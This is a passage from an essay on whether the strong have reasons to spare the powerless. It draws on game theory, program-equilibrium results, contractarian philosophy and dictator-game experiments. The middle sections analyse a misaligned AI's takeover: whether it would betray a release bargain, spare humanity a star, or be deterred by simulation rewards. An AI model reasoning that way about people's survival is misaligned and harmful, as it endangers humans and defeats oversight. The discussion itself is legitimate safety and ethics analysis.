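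The stronger party can also offer the guardian a share of its gains. It earns 2 points a round more by exploiting the ward than by cooperating with it, so it could give the guardian 1 point a round not to intervene, and both would gain. Only a guardian who values the ward's welfare at more than 1 point a round will refuse.

Even a loyal guardian may be too weak to protect both itself and its ward. Suppose the stronger party can gain 2 points a round by exploiting the guardian and 2 more by exploiting the ward, and the guardian's retaliation can cost the stronger party 4 points a round. That is enough to protect the guardian alone. But if the stronger party betrays both, it gains 4 points in the first round, and in each later round the retaliation only cancels its gain from exploitation, leaving it with what it would have earned by cooperating. No δ below 1 is then enough to deter it, and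 the guardian has to choose whom to defend.

Guardianship also leaves the ward unprotected from its own guardian. For example, an owner may sue a neighbour who beats his dog but still beat the dog himself. Some philosophers propose that trustees represent the powerless in the moral bargain itself, which raises related problems about who appoints the trustees and why the strong should listen to them.

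### Reasoning alike

Reputation, guardians and retaliation all depend on what happens after the stronger party acts. According to a different line of thought, two rational players should cooperate even if they meet only once and nobody ever finds out what they did.

Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1985 that two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who know that they are both perfectly rational should expect to reach the same answer, because they face the same problem. The only possible outcomes are then that both cooperate, for 3 points each, or that both defect, for 1 each, so each should cooperate. He called this superrationality. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) explains that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport had argued along these lines in the 1960s, and that many decision theorists reject Hofstadter's claim that similar reasoning is enough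 to justify cooperating.

The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *r*, cooperating earns 3r on average and defecting earns 5(1 − r) + r. Cooperating earns more when *r* is above 5/7, about 71%. Philosophers dispute whether *r* should count at all. Some argue that it shouldn't, because your choice can't cause the other player's, and defecting earns more whatever the other player has chosen.

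It is also hard to get *r* that high. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, two agents can consult the same decision theory and still reach different decisions because they model the situation differently, notice different evidence and take different shortcuts.

Superrationality faces a more basic obstacle in protecting the powerless. Superrational players cooperate because they benefit from their partner's cooperation. A jailer whose payoff is the same whatever the prisoner decides has no such reason to be kind, even if the two reason identically.

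### Programs that read each other

Barasz and colleagues made the vague idea of similar reasoning precise enough to prove theorems about. In their model, two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code before choosing. Earlier game theorists had designed a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two such programs defect against each other if their code differs at all. Even an irrelevant comment is enough, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out about a program of the same type. Having each program simulate the other doesn't work either, because each simulation would contain another, without end.

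FairBot instead searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, no defector can trick FairBot into cooperating.

When FairBot meets FairBot, both cooperate, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which says that if a system can prove that "P is provable" implies P, then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P were provable, FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs find that proof. This works even if the two programs are written in different languages.

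FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as FairBot's main defect, because it could have earned 5 points instead of 3 by defecting. To exclude such opponents, they designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table gives each program's earnings under Axelrod's payoffs.

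| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against a constant defector | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four opponents by identifying and exploiting the one that always cooperates. Reading an opponent's code before the first move removes the doubt that protected powerless parties in the 44% example, so the stronger party doesn't have to risk testing the weaker one.

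A more encouraging theorem from Barasz and colleagues shows that a program of this logical type cannot cooperate with FairBot while exploiting CooperateBot unless it examines how its opponent would treat some third program. Simpler programs that cooperate with FairBot must therefore also cooperate with CooperateBot, which cannot retaliate. A stronger party may likewise treat the powerless decently because its method for recognising good partners is crude, in which case a better method would end that treatment.

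The same setting allows guardians, programs that cooperate only with opponents they can prove would cooperate with CooperateBot. Against a guardian, FairBot passes this test and earns 3 points, while PrudentBot fails and earns 1. PrudentBot scores 2 points more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and 2 fewer against each guardian, so cooperating with the helpless CooperateBots scores higher overall if guardians outnumber them.

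None of these results requires Hofstadter's view of rationality. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that an agent concerned only with the causal effects of its actions can still submit a program like FairBot, since the other program reads the code and responds to it. But the agents must be able to read and understand each other. An infant can't, and neither could most humans dealing with an advanced AI, which is part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument against relying on AI promises.

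### Hoping for the same from someone stronger

In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher tries to base something like the Golden Rule on the links between one's own choices and those of others who reason similarly. On his view, people should treat those weaker than themselves as they hope to be treated by those stronger.

This version can protect someone with no power at all, because the reward for sparing them comes from a stronger party. Suppose you can gain 2 points by exploiting someone weaker, and a stronger party could take 3 points from you. Let *s* be the probability that such a party exists, and let *l* be the increase in its probability of sparing you if you spare the weaker one. Sparing them is worthwhile when 3*sl* > 2, so *sl* must exceed two-thirds, which is a demanding condition. If the stronger party could take 300 points, *sl* would only need to exceed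 about 0.7%. Much of the argument's appeal comes from cases like this, where the possible loss is enormous.

The difficult quantity is *l*. The stronger party doesn't need to know or care what you did, so *l* is above zero only if your decision is evidence about its decision. All the doubts about whether agents reason alike therefore apply here. An agent that believes nobody is above it will also set *s* near zero, and the agents with the most power to do harm are the most likely to believe this.

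An agent might avoid both problems by choosing the policy it would have wanted before it knew which party it was going to be. A commenter on Soares's essay on decision theory thinks this is the most likely way for decision theory to lead AIs to treat humans well, but admits that the idea could be crazy. An agent that didn't know whether it would be the farmer or the hen would want farmers to be gentle. But the farmer already knows which he is, and it is hard to see what he gains by deciding as though he didn't.

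### Soares and his critics

Soares wrote that essay, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), to argue against a hope held by some people who follow logical decision theories. Under these theories, an agent takes account of how others may have predicted its reasoning, and should cooperate in some one-shot dilemmas. These people hoped that an AI using such a theory might therefore leave humanity a few stars, even if it only wanted to make as many paperclips as possible.

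Soares replies that these agents cooperate only where cooperating gets them more of what they want, so they defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. He allows one exception, in which 10% of the opponents an agent expects to meet are such rocks and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that are good to rocks. The agent will then be good to rocks. This is the guardian case again. With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent that exploits the rocks gains 2 points in a tenth of its encounters and loses 2 in each of the others.

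But Soares thinks the actual proportions are nothing like this. He adds that agents count in proportion to what they can offer. If an AI can get half the reachable universe by betraying humans, friendly strangers would have to offer it about that much to change its mind, and he doubts that all of them together would offer that much.

Soares argues that people who still control whether to release an AI could bargain with it for themselves only if their decision depended on whether that particular AI would later keep its side. Suppose they can't tell, guess that there is a 50% chance it will hand over half the universe, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe beats the alternatives. They would have released a treacherous AI on the same guess, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that kept the bargain.

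One critic, in the comments, accepts all this for large shares but objects that Soares argues against the wrong claim. The critic thinks it more plausible that a misaligned AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on the people then alive. Soares does discuss a single star system. He argues that the AI would keep even that unless there were a real chance that the humans' decision had depended on its own, and that a superintelligence could rule this out with about 75 bits of evidence, or odds of about 4 × 10²² to one.

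The critic seems to me to have the stronger argument on the practical question, and Soares on the theoretical one. When sparing people takes a trillionth of an agent's resources, a very weak reason is enough, and ruling out one such reason doesn't rule out the rest. But the remaining candidates, such as a slight preference for leaving people alone or compensation from someone who cares about them, don't follow from decision theory. The critic also warns that an AI willing to give up that small share could still kill hundreds of millions of people while taking over.

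Soares thinks an AI could store scans of human brains in case it later met aliens willing to buy them, but he credits any such rescue to the aliens' compassion. Another commenter suggests that the buyers could be humans in other branches of the universe, on the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome occurs. Humans in branches where they succeeded in building a safe AI could give some resources to the paperclip-maker's goals in return for the lives of people in branches where they failed.

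Soares objects that the survivors would have to guess which of many strange goals had led to their counterparts' deaths. He also thinks they should spend the resources on themselves, and that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two small ones. A third commenter strongly disagrees, because a tiny fraction of a universe nearly satisfies one person's wants. How much the survivors would give up depends heavily on who is right. If value keeps growing in step with resources, they have little reason to give up any, but if it levels off, they can rescue people elsewhere while losing almost nothing they value.

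In *Logical Decision Theories*, Noosphere89 (2022) argues that an infinite multiverse contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many hostile AIs, so the two sides have equal bargaining power and each should get half. A reply to the post points out that infinite groups can still have unequal weight. The argument also justifies too many claims, because lovers of paperclips, gold obelisks and molecular corkscrews could each claim half on the same grounds.

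Humans could use simulations to reward an AI without knowing in advance what it wants. In the version Soares criticizes, humans promise to run many copies of the AI later and reward those that behaved well, so that the AI can't be sure it isn't one of the copies. He supposes that the humans ask for half the universe and offer 1% of the universe as the reward. The AI gets one universe of paperclips if it takes everything and 0.51 if it complies.

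The calculation changes if the AI is asked to give up less. Suppose that successful civilisations simulate young AIs and give four planets to each one that leaves its humans a single planet. By leaving the planet, an AI loses one planet if its world is real and gains four if its world is a simulation, so it should comply if it thinks the chance of being simulated is above 20%. Two of Soares's objections still apply. An AI might find ways to tell that its world is real, for instance by building more computing power than any simulator could plausibly supply. There is also no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans, when they might equally want to reward efficiency or some arbitrary goal, such as making corkscrews.

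The first objection has an answer if the AI must commit before it can run such tests. The second is weaker if the most likely simulators are descendants of people much like those whose lives are at stake, since they would have an obvious reason to care. Both answers work only if the AI takes the possibility seriously at the moment of takeover, when delay could mean losing far more than a planet.

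## The philosophical argument about who is left out of mutual advantage

The strong may have only weak self-interested reasons to spare a powerless party, but that does not settle how they ought to behave. However, some philosophers hold that justice, or even all of morality, consists of rules that benefit everyone who keeps them. On that view, someone who can neither help nor harm others may have no claim on them.

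### Hume's powerless creatures

The best-known version of the problem comes from Hume's *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He writes that we would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures", but strictly speaking we would be under no restraint of justice towards them. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Hume says this relationship could not be called a society, because a society requires some degree of equality. We would command and they would obey, and only our compassion would limit what we did to them.

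Hume mostly uses "justice" to mean the rules of property and promising. He thinks these rules exist only because they are useful, and he supports this by imagining conditions in which they wouldn't be. If nature supplied everything people wanted, nobody would bother to divide it up, just as nobody owns the air. If everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they wouldn't need contracts. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will save them. The rules are useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but work can produce more, and where people favour themselves but can see the advantage of restraint. Hume thinks the rules would also be useless in the case of the weak creatures, because dominating them never inconveniences the strong.

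Suppose one of these creatures has stored food for the winter. Under the laws of humanity I mustn't let it starve, but I may take the store and feed the creature as I see fit. Under justice the store belongs to the creature, and I may not take it even if I would be a kind master. So humanity does impose a duty, but the weak creatures have no say in what they are owed. Hume treats failures of kindness as real faults. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he notes that we blame a father for neglecting his child because the neglect shows a lack of natural affection.

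Hume's conclusion depends on whose benefit counts. Property rights would be very useful to the creatures. Justice is useless here only if the public it serves includes only those who can make trouble for one another, and Hume gives no separate argument for that limit. A reader could agree that justice rests entirely on usefulness, count the creatures' interests too, and conclude that they should have property.

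Hume says that humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. He also says that the superiority of Europeans over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" and made Europeans throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that he thought the Europeans were mistaken. The example also counts against relying on humanity to protect people whom justice leaves out, since the Europeans abandoned both.

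Hume's last example is women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery. He says men acting together are strong enough to keep this up, but women usually have enough leverage over individual men, through charm and persuasion, to break the alliance and share in the rights of society. He similarly explains how justice spreads from families to societies, and then to dealings between societies, as far as people find it to their mutual advantage.

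### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by agreement*, first published in 1986, David Gauthier tried to derive the whole of morality from mutual advantage. He begins with the economists' assumption that a rational person maximises their own utility. When everyone does this directly, as in the prisoner's dilemma, they can all end up worse off than necessary. Gauthier therefore treats morality as a bargain in which rational people all accept limits on the pursuit of their own interests. The bargainers know who they are and what they can offer, and they take no interest in one another's welfare.

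Someone who has made such a bargain may still gain by breaking it. Gauthier responds by comparing dispositions instead of single acts. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the most profitable option. A *constrained maximiser* keeps to cooperative terms with people it expects to do the same, as long as cooperating leaves it better off than no cooperation would. Gauthier assumes that people can partly tell which kind of person they are dealing with.

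Axelrod's payoffs show when constraint is worthwhile. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in a population whose members meet at random and play once. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability *p* and earn 3 points each, and otherwise earn 1. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability *q*, earning 5 points and leaving the victim with 0, and otherwise both earn 1. On average a constrained maximiser then earns 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q, and a straightforward one earns 1 + 4rq. Constraint earns more if

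p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population is constrained, honest people must be at least 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled.

A person gains from being constrained only when partners check their character and then contribute something. A partner with nothing to contribute offers no such gain, and neither does one who can contribute but can't judge character. A small child, for example, may trust honest and dishonest adults equally, so that *p* equals *q*. With such partners the ratio is 1, and deceiving them earns more than being honest unless somebody else is watching. Gauthier's theory therefore gives less protection to both the gullible and the helpless.

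Protection also depends on what else the stronger party could do. Suppose a tenant's rent is worth 10 a year to a landowner, and sheep on the same land would bring in 8, so both sides gain from an agreement. If the price of wool rises and the sheep would bring in 12, the landowner no longer gains from any agreement with the tenant, although the tenant works as hard as before. Gauthier's theory then sets no limit on how the landowner clears the land. If the cheapest way were to burn the cottage with the tenant asleep inside, the only obstacles would be other people's reactions and any pity the landowner happened to feel.

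Gauthier restricts what people may do before they bargain. Under his version of a principle from John Locke, nobody may improve their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been without them, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The reason to follow this principle is the prospect of cooperation, so it does not protect the tenant, or anyone else, from people who have no wish to cooperate with them.

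Gauthier admits that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Eggers (2017) quotes this passage in *Applied ethics*, a chapter on whether contractarianism can handle practical moral problems, and finds similar conclusions in other contractarians. Thomas Hobbes left it to the ruler to decide whether a child born with deformities counted as human, and allowed mothers in the state of nature to abandon their newborns. The German philosopher Peter Stemmer excludes animals, seriously disabled people and future generations, and gives children only partial protection.

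Stemmer says that a being must have interests, power and reason to be part of a contractarian morality. Eggers argues that power is the decisive condition. A party must be able to do something that others want protection from, or give them something they couldn't get as easily without an agreement. The parties needn't want the same things, since one neighbour can swap cherries for another's pears. They need reason only so that others can rely on them to control their own behaviour.

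### Accepting the exclusion of animals

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that animals have no rights, but his theory differs from Gauthier's in whom it excludes. He draws on John Rawls, who has people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or place in society. He also uses T. M. Scanlon's version, in which moral rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject if they wanted to reach an unforced agreement. Neither version gives weight to bargaining power, so Hume's weak but rational creatures would have full rights, as would rational Martians. Carruthers excludes only beings that aren't rational agents, meaning those who can follow general rules and consider what would happen if most people adopted them.

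Carruthers's essay *The Animals Issue* modifies the position of his 1992 book of the same name. In the essay, he assumes that most animals feel pain and can suffer, but still concludes that nothing we do to them violates any rights. He agrees that it would be wrong for teenagers to set fire to a cat, so he has to explain why without appealing to the cat's rights.

Cruelty to animals may be wrong because it upsets people who love them. Carruthers finds this explanation insufficient. He imagines an astronaut, Astrid, who leaves the solar system for ever with only a cat for company and, out of boredom, uses it as a dartboard. Nobody will ever find out, yet what she does still seems wrong. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of the 1992 book, he compares this with her throwing darts at the *Mona Lisa*, which he would allow if she owns it.

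Carruthers's own explanation is that torturing the cat shows that Astrid is cruel. Cruelty is a bad trait because cruel people are likely to be cruel to other people, who do have rights. He argues that we already judge some harmless acts by the character they reveal. A doctor who calmly goes on drinking while a man has a heart attack in a bar full of other doctors may do him no harm, but she is still callous. In his view, a kind person helps an animal for the animal's own sake, and philosophers appeal to human interests only to explain why kindness is a virtue.

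On Carruthers's view, an animal's protection depends on whether people who hurt animals also tend to hurt humans. He thinks this link is partly a product of Western culture, where parents use pets to teach children kindness. A dog slowly strangled to improve the taste of its meat suffers just as much in any society, but Carruthers says the person strangling it would not be displaying cruelty in a society that treats animals purely as a resource.

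Boonin-Vail, in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* (1994), grants Carruthers both indirect arguments but contends that they condemn factory farming too. Carruthers had suggested that people distressed by factory farming avoid thinking about it, since it happens out of sight. Boonin-Vail replies that some people do think about it and can't help being upset. Behind the veil of ignorance, anyone might turn out to be one of them, and the risk of serious distress outweighs the small benefit of having meat sauce instead of tomato sauce. Carruthers had also argued that farm workers aren't cruel, because they are earning a living. Boonin-Vail replies that customers don't have this excuse, since they pay for the suffering because they slightly prefer meat lasagne to vegetable lasagne. He adds that being unable to watch the suffering doesn't excuse them, just as it wouldn't excuse a man who hires a killer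 because he can't bring himself to murder his wife.

Carruthers could answer that buying meat doesn't predict how someone will treat people. *Contractualism on animals (1)*, a handout for one of his courses, says that a butcher can be a good father. This is probably true, since most people eat meat and few of them are cruel to their neighbours. But if Carruthers relies on it, his theory protects animals only from the kinds of harm that predict harm to humans. An industry can then avoid moral criticism by keeping the suffering away from its customers.

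Shane Courtland argues from self-interest alone that strong individuals need to care about the weak, because other strong individuals will refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't. Eggers replies that we might not let someone who torments cats look after our children, but we would still do business with them. He adds that the evidence linking violence against animals to violence against people comes from societies that already teach children to care about the weak, so Courtland would have to show that the link also holds among people who had never learned any moral rules about the weak.

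### Treating the exclusion as a refutation

Other philosophers conclude that a theory of justice that leaves out infants and severely disabled people must be wrong. In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan contrasted justice as reciprocity, which gives rights only to contributors, with subject-centred justice, which gives people rights because of what they are like, for example because they have needs. He also argued that whether someone can contribute depends on how a society organises its cooperation. A person who can't read may be a good farmhand but of little use in an office. The people who shape the economy therefore help decide who counts as a contributor, and a theory that gives rights only to contributors can't be used to judge whether they decided fairly.

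Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), objected that we normally think justice matters most where power is most unequal, whereas on Hume's account that is where it stops applying. Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) extends the criticism to Rawls, whose theory is much kinder to the weak than Gauthier's. She argues that contract theorists confuse who designs the rules with whom the rules are for. Because only rational adults can design the rules, the theorists assume that the rules exist for rational adults. In her view, a just society guarantees every person a minimum level of certain capabilities, including health and bodily safety, regardless of what they can give back. She takes a similar approach to animals.

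Gauthier can reply that he was looking for rules that would bind someone who cares about nobody. If no such rule protects the helpless, that may be unwelcome, but it doesn't show that he made a mistake. Buchanan and Nussbaum say that infants have rights, but they don't give a selfish person any selfish reason to respect those rights. Much of the dispute is therefore over what a theory of justice should do.

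If the aim is to describe what people mean by justice, the critics have the better case. Gauthier's account seems wrong even about people the bargain protects. Suppose someone robs a blind man who is a useful member of society. In Gauthier's theory, the robber's mistake is like breaking a profitable contract, and the blind man's loss matters only because he wouldn't have agreed to terms that allowed it. Most people would say the robbery is wrong because of what it does to him.

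Hume avoids part of this criticism because he never claims that justice is the whole of morality. Scanlon similarly treats his contract as an account of only part of morality. Gauthier can't add a separate duty of kindness without giving up his attempt to derive morality from self-interest. Hume and Nussbaum still disagree about whether the powerless have a claim of their own or only depend on other people's compassion. The difference matters most when people stop feeling compassionate, because a right still gives the victim's defenders something to appeal to.

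### Repairs

Several philosophers have tried to include the excluded groups without giving up the idea of a contract. The table lists the groups each proposal would include if it worked.

| Repair | Infants | Adults who become disabled | People born with severe disabilities | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical agreement | Partly | If they can still give something back | If they can give something back | A few, such as horses |
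| Trustees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The chance of becoming disabled oneself | No | Yes | No | No |
| The affections of contracting parties | If someone cares about them | If someone cares about them | If someone cares about them | Mostly pets |

Modern contractarians claim only that rational people would agree to certain rules. Eggers makes this point in reply to Hume, whose objections to social contract theory concern actual consent. Hume argued that there was no record of any contract, that our ancestors' promises couldn't bind us, and that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language doesn't consent to a government merely by staying in the country. On the modern view, a patient in a coma is left out because other people would gain nothing by agreeing with the patient. The inability to sign an agreement, which people sometimes suppose is why infants and animals are excluded, is irrelevant.

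Hypothetical agreement therefore helps only those who can't negotiate but can give something back. Eggers thinks a horse may qualify, because horses behave differently towards people who treat them well. But he notes that these benefits count only if people can't get them by force, and that only some people value them. A caged hen doesn't qualify, since the farmer can collect her eggs without her goodwill.

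A second approach appoints trustees to bargain for those who can't bargain for themselves, as a court may appoint a lawyer for a child. Carruthers objects that people would appoint a trustee for an animal only if they already believed that its interests deserve protection, which the contract was supposed to establish. He adds that animals' trustees would have no reason to accept less than equal rights, and that other people could demand trustees for mountains and ancient buildings. The last point is the weakest because a building has no interests to represent, although the handout argues that a tree at least has a good of its own.

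The charge of circularity is decisive against anyone who wants to derive morality from non-moral premises. It matters less to someone who already believes that infants count and wants to work out what they are owed. They can imagine a trustee for an infant and ask which rules the infant would have reason to refuse. But the trustee has only the bargaining power that the other parties choose to allow, so this method gives the strong no new reason to respect the infant's claims.

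Tom Regan suggested a related change, in which people behind the veil of ignorance wouldn't know their own species. Carruthers replies that the veil hides features people already consider morally irrelevant, such as race and sex, but that they disagree about whether species is irrelevant. The weakness of this reply is that it builds moral beliefs into the design of the veil. Carruthers acknowledges this and prefers Scanlon's version, where a woman can veto a rule that favours men. But only rational agents have a veto there, and Regan disputes that they should be the only ones.

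The third repair relies on the fact that anyone may have an accident or develop dementia. Suppose a rule of care takes 2 units from each able person and gives each disabled person 30. A self-interested person whose chance of becoming disabled is *d* will accept the rule if 30d > 2(1 − d), which means *d* is above 6.25%. Someone who learns from a genetic test that their risk is only 3% would reject it. So this protection becomes weaker as people learn more about their own prospects.

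The insurance argument also doesn't cover people who are disabled from birth, because a healthy adult knows that this can't happen to them. An insurance scheme can cover only people who contributed before their accident. Supporters of the argument reply that it would be intolerable to protect one group and not the other, but a self-interested bargainer has no reason to share this moral judgement. *Contractualism and Animals* raises two further problems, both about dementia. Some people say they wouldn't want to be kept alive once they were senile. And if severe dementia destroys the person, nobody can protect their own future interests by protecting the patient who remains.

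The most promising way to protect those left out is to appeal to what the contracting parties already care about. The philosopher G. R. Grice argued in 1967 that young children have too little bargaining power to have fundamental rights of their own, but that adults who love them would insist on rules to protect them. Stemmer thinks this achieves little because not everyone loves children. He believes the only interest all parties share is in having a next generation to take over their duties, and that this doesn't support a general ban on hurting or killing children.

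Eggers replies with the example of the cherries and pears. Someone who cares nothing for animals might still accept a ban on beating horses in return for something else. The indifferent can block such a deal only if they want nothing the others can offer and are so numerous that the others can't manage without them. He considers this unlikely and blames the harsh conclusions of Hobbes, Gauthier and Stemmer on their narrow idea of self-interest. But once affections count, the content of morality depends on how many people care about whom, and how strongly, which philosophers can't work out by reasoning alone.

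Gauthier left affections out of his theory because he worried that other people could exploit them. The parents of a disabled child would give up a great deal to keep the child safe, so people who don't care about the child could make the parents bear the burden. Protecting the weak then falls to those who love them, and an orphan whom nobody loves gets nothing.

Protection through other people's feelings may also be too weak. Suppose my car is blocking the exit of a mine, and you will be trapped inside for five days until I move it. *Contractualism and Animals* argues that you may destroy the car to escape, however fond of it I am. No parent would accept the same reasoning about a child. Carruthers concludes that the contract must give infants and senile people full rights, because their relatives would otherwise band together and resist with violence. This argument again relies on retaliation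 by guardians, so it makes the rights of the weak depend on how hard their relatives would fight.

He extends the protection to people without relatives through a slippery-slope argument. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or a slow learner from someone with a severe mental disability, so unscrupulous people could abuse any rule that drew one. The line between humans and other animals is much clearer, so he thinks excluding animals is safe.

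Both arguments have difficulties. Some activists have used violence on behalf of animals, which might seem to threaten social peace just as angry relatives would. Carruthers discounts this because the activists act on moral beliefs, which the contract may not presuppose. He is right that fanatics shouldn't be able to make their beliefs part of morality by threatening people, but parents who threaten violence are also using force to get their way. Many societies have also practised infanticide without collapsing. Carruthers answers that these societies justified it with religious beliefs, often lived close to starvation, and usually withdrew support instead of killing directly. Even so, their example suggests that a society can remain stable without protecting every infant.

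### People who do not exist yet

Time, not weakness, prevents future people from reciprocating, and δ is zero between them and anyone alive now. Gauthier includes "the unborn" in his list of the excluded, yet elsewhere in the book he argues that generations overlap, and that cooperation between neighbouring generations indirectly connects people throughout history.

Joseph Heath has developed this idea, arguing that philosophers often wrongly assume people can cooperate only if each repays whoever helped them. A pension scheme doesn't work that way. Suppose everyone works for one period of life and is retired for the next. Each worker gives up 2 units to support a retired person, who values that support at 3 because they can no longer earn. Workers support only those retired people who paid when it was their turn, so a worker who refuses to pay keeps the 2 but gets nothing in retirement.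 Paying is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the next generation will keep the scheme going is above two-thirds, although no worker is ever repaid by the person they supported. Like any repeated game with a known last round, the scheme unravels if everyone knows which generation will be the last.

Pensions pass resources from younger people to older ones, but protecting future people requires passing them the other way. Axel Gosseries distinguishes these directions in his work on reciprocity between generations. In the second, each generation repays what it received from its parents by passing at least as much on to its children. Barry doubted that receiving a benefit creates any such duty. He argued that someone who enjoys a toffee apple from a stranger is not obliged to start giving toffee apples to other people. Repayment also cannot explain why the first generation would have a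 duty, because it has nothing to repay.

Adults who rely on their children for pensions have a selfish reason to leave them a working economy, because the children could refuse to support parents who ruined it. If a generation would gain 1 unit by felling a forest but lose 2 when its children cut pensions in response, it would keep the forest. The threat of lower pensions protects the next generation from harms that it notices while its parents are still alive.

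Some harms affect only distant generations. Suppose a generation saves 10 units by burying waste in cheap drums that will leak after two hundred years, harming the people alive then by 1,000. Its children lose nothing and may even inherit part of the savings, so they have no selfish reason to punish their parents. The people who will be harmed can't punish them because they haven't been born yet.

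The chain can still work if somebody can repair the damage. Suppose digging up the drums costs 30 at any time before they leak. The last generation before the leak would have to pay this or face angry children, so it has a reason to penalise its own parents for leaving the drums in the ground. Those parents can expect this, which gives them a reason to penalise theirs. If each generation knows about the drums and depends enough on its children's support, the cost can be passed back to the people who buried them, and 30 is more than the 10 they saved.

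But if nobody can repair the damage, as when a species dies out or poison is already spreading slowly through deep groundwater, the generation before the victims could have done nothing about it. The victims therefore have no reason to punish that generation, and that generation has no reason to punish the one before it.

Generations could in principle enforce a rule even in this case. Each could refuse to support parents who had polluted, or who had failed to punish polluters among their own parents, and so on. Withholding a pension saves money, so the punishment would be cheap. But the same system could enforce almost any rule, including one that required every generation to build a pyramid. Reciprocity can help explain how people would keep a rule once they had it, but it gives them no reason to choose one that protects people two hundred years away.

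Affection may provide a reason that covers some of that distance. Rawls at one point had the people behind the veil of ignorance represent family lines, so that they would care about their descendants. Carruthers objects that some people don't have children and could reasonably reject rules based on other people's concern for theirs. Affection also becomes less specific with distance, since a child born seven generations from now may have as many as 128 ancestors in ours, none of whom will ever meet the child. In laboratory experiments, people sometimes leave resources for later groups who can't repay them, but when those groups are strangers, concern for one's own descendants can explain only part of this behaviour.

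## Experiments with people and language models

A purely self-interested person would give nothing to someone who can't respond. Economists and psychologists have tested this prediction with games in which one person divides some money and the other has much, little, or no say in the outcome.

### Offers with and without a veto

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. In the dictator game, the other person cannot reject the split. Comparing offers in the two games gives a rough measure of how much generosity depends on the other person's power to respond.

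According to Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025), most offers in the ultimatum game are between 30% and 50% of the sum, and responders typically insist on more than 25%. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who expected this would offer almost nothing.

In a 1994 experiment, Forsythe and colleagues found that people offered clearly less in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, than in the ultimatum game. They concluded that a taste for fairness cannot by itself explain offers in the ultimatum game. Dictators still give something on average. The usual estimate is 20% to 30% of the money, based partly on Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled hundreds of versions of the dictator game. Individual giving varies widely, with many dictators keeping everything and others splitting the money equally.

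MobLab, a company that runs economic games for students, found in its own large data set that dictator offers were 10.7 percentage points lower than ultimatum offers. The gap hardly depended on how many rounds the students played. If a typical ultimatum offer is 40%, the dictator offer would be about 29%, so most of the generosity in these games doesn't depend on the recipient's power to reject the offer.

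Using the veto also hurts the responder. Someone who rejects 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to cost the proposer 80. Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) shows that, in a model combining social preferences with moral concerns, people reject a positive offer only if they have some spite. Moral concerns alone can't produce a rejection, but they raise the lowest offer that a spiteful person will accept. The threat of a veto works because proposers expect some responders to give up money to hurt a greedy proposer.

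### When dictators can also take

The standard dictator game only lets the stronger side decide whether to give. Most powerless parties face a stronger side that can also take what they already have.

In John List's *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), both players received money, and some dictators could take from the other player as well as give. Being able to take even a small amount made giving much less common. When dictators could take more, giving fell further and many took money, though not all took as much as they could. Nicholas Bardsley found a similar effect in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (2008). He argued that much of the giving in the standard game is a response to the experiment itself. A person who receives money from a researcher and is asked how much to pass on may reasonably infer that the researcher expects a gift. If the person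 could also take money, leaving the other player's share alone already looks considerate.

These results weaken the case for expecting a quarter of the surplus to reach people without power. But List also found that when both players had worked for their money, most dictators neither gave nor took. They seem to have respected the other player's earnings even though nobody could make them.

Ownership can matter even when nobody has earned anything. In *Ethics in economic decision-making*, Leliveld (2009) asked 77 students at Leiden University to divide 100 chips with another person who could reject the division. Each chip was worth 8 cents to the student and 4 cents to the other person. Three of the versions had identical payoffs but differed in where a picture showed the chips lying and in whether the students decided how many chips to give, how many the other person would get, or how many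 to take.

| Position of the chips | Chips left to the recipient | Value to the student | Value to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's side (giving) | 49.00 | €4.08 | €1.96 |
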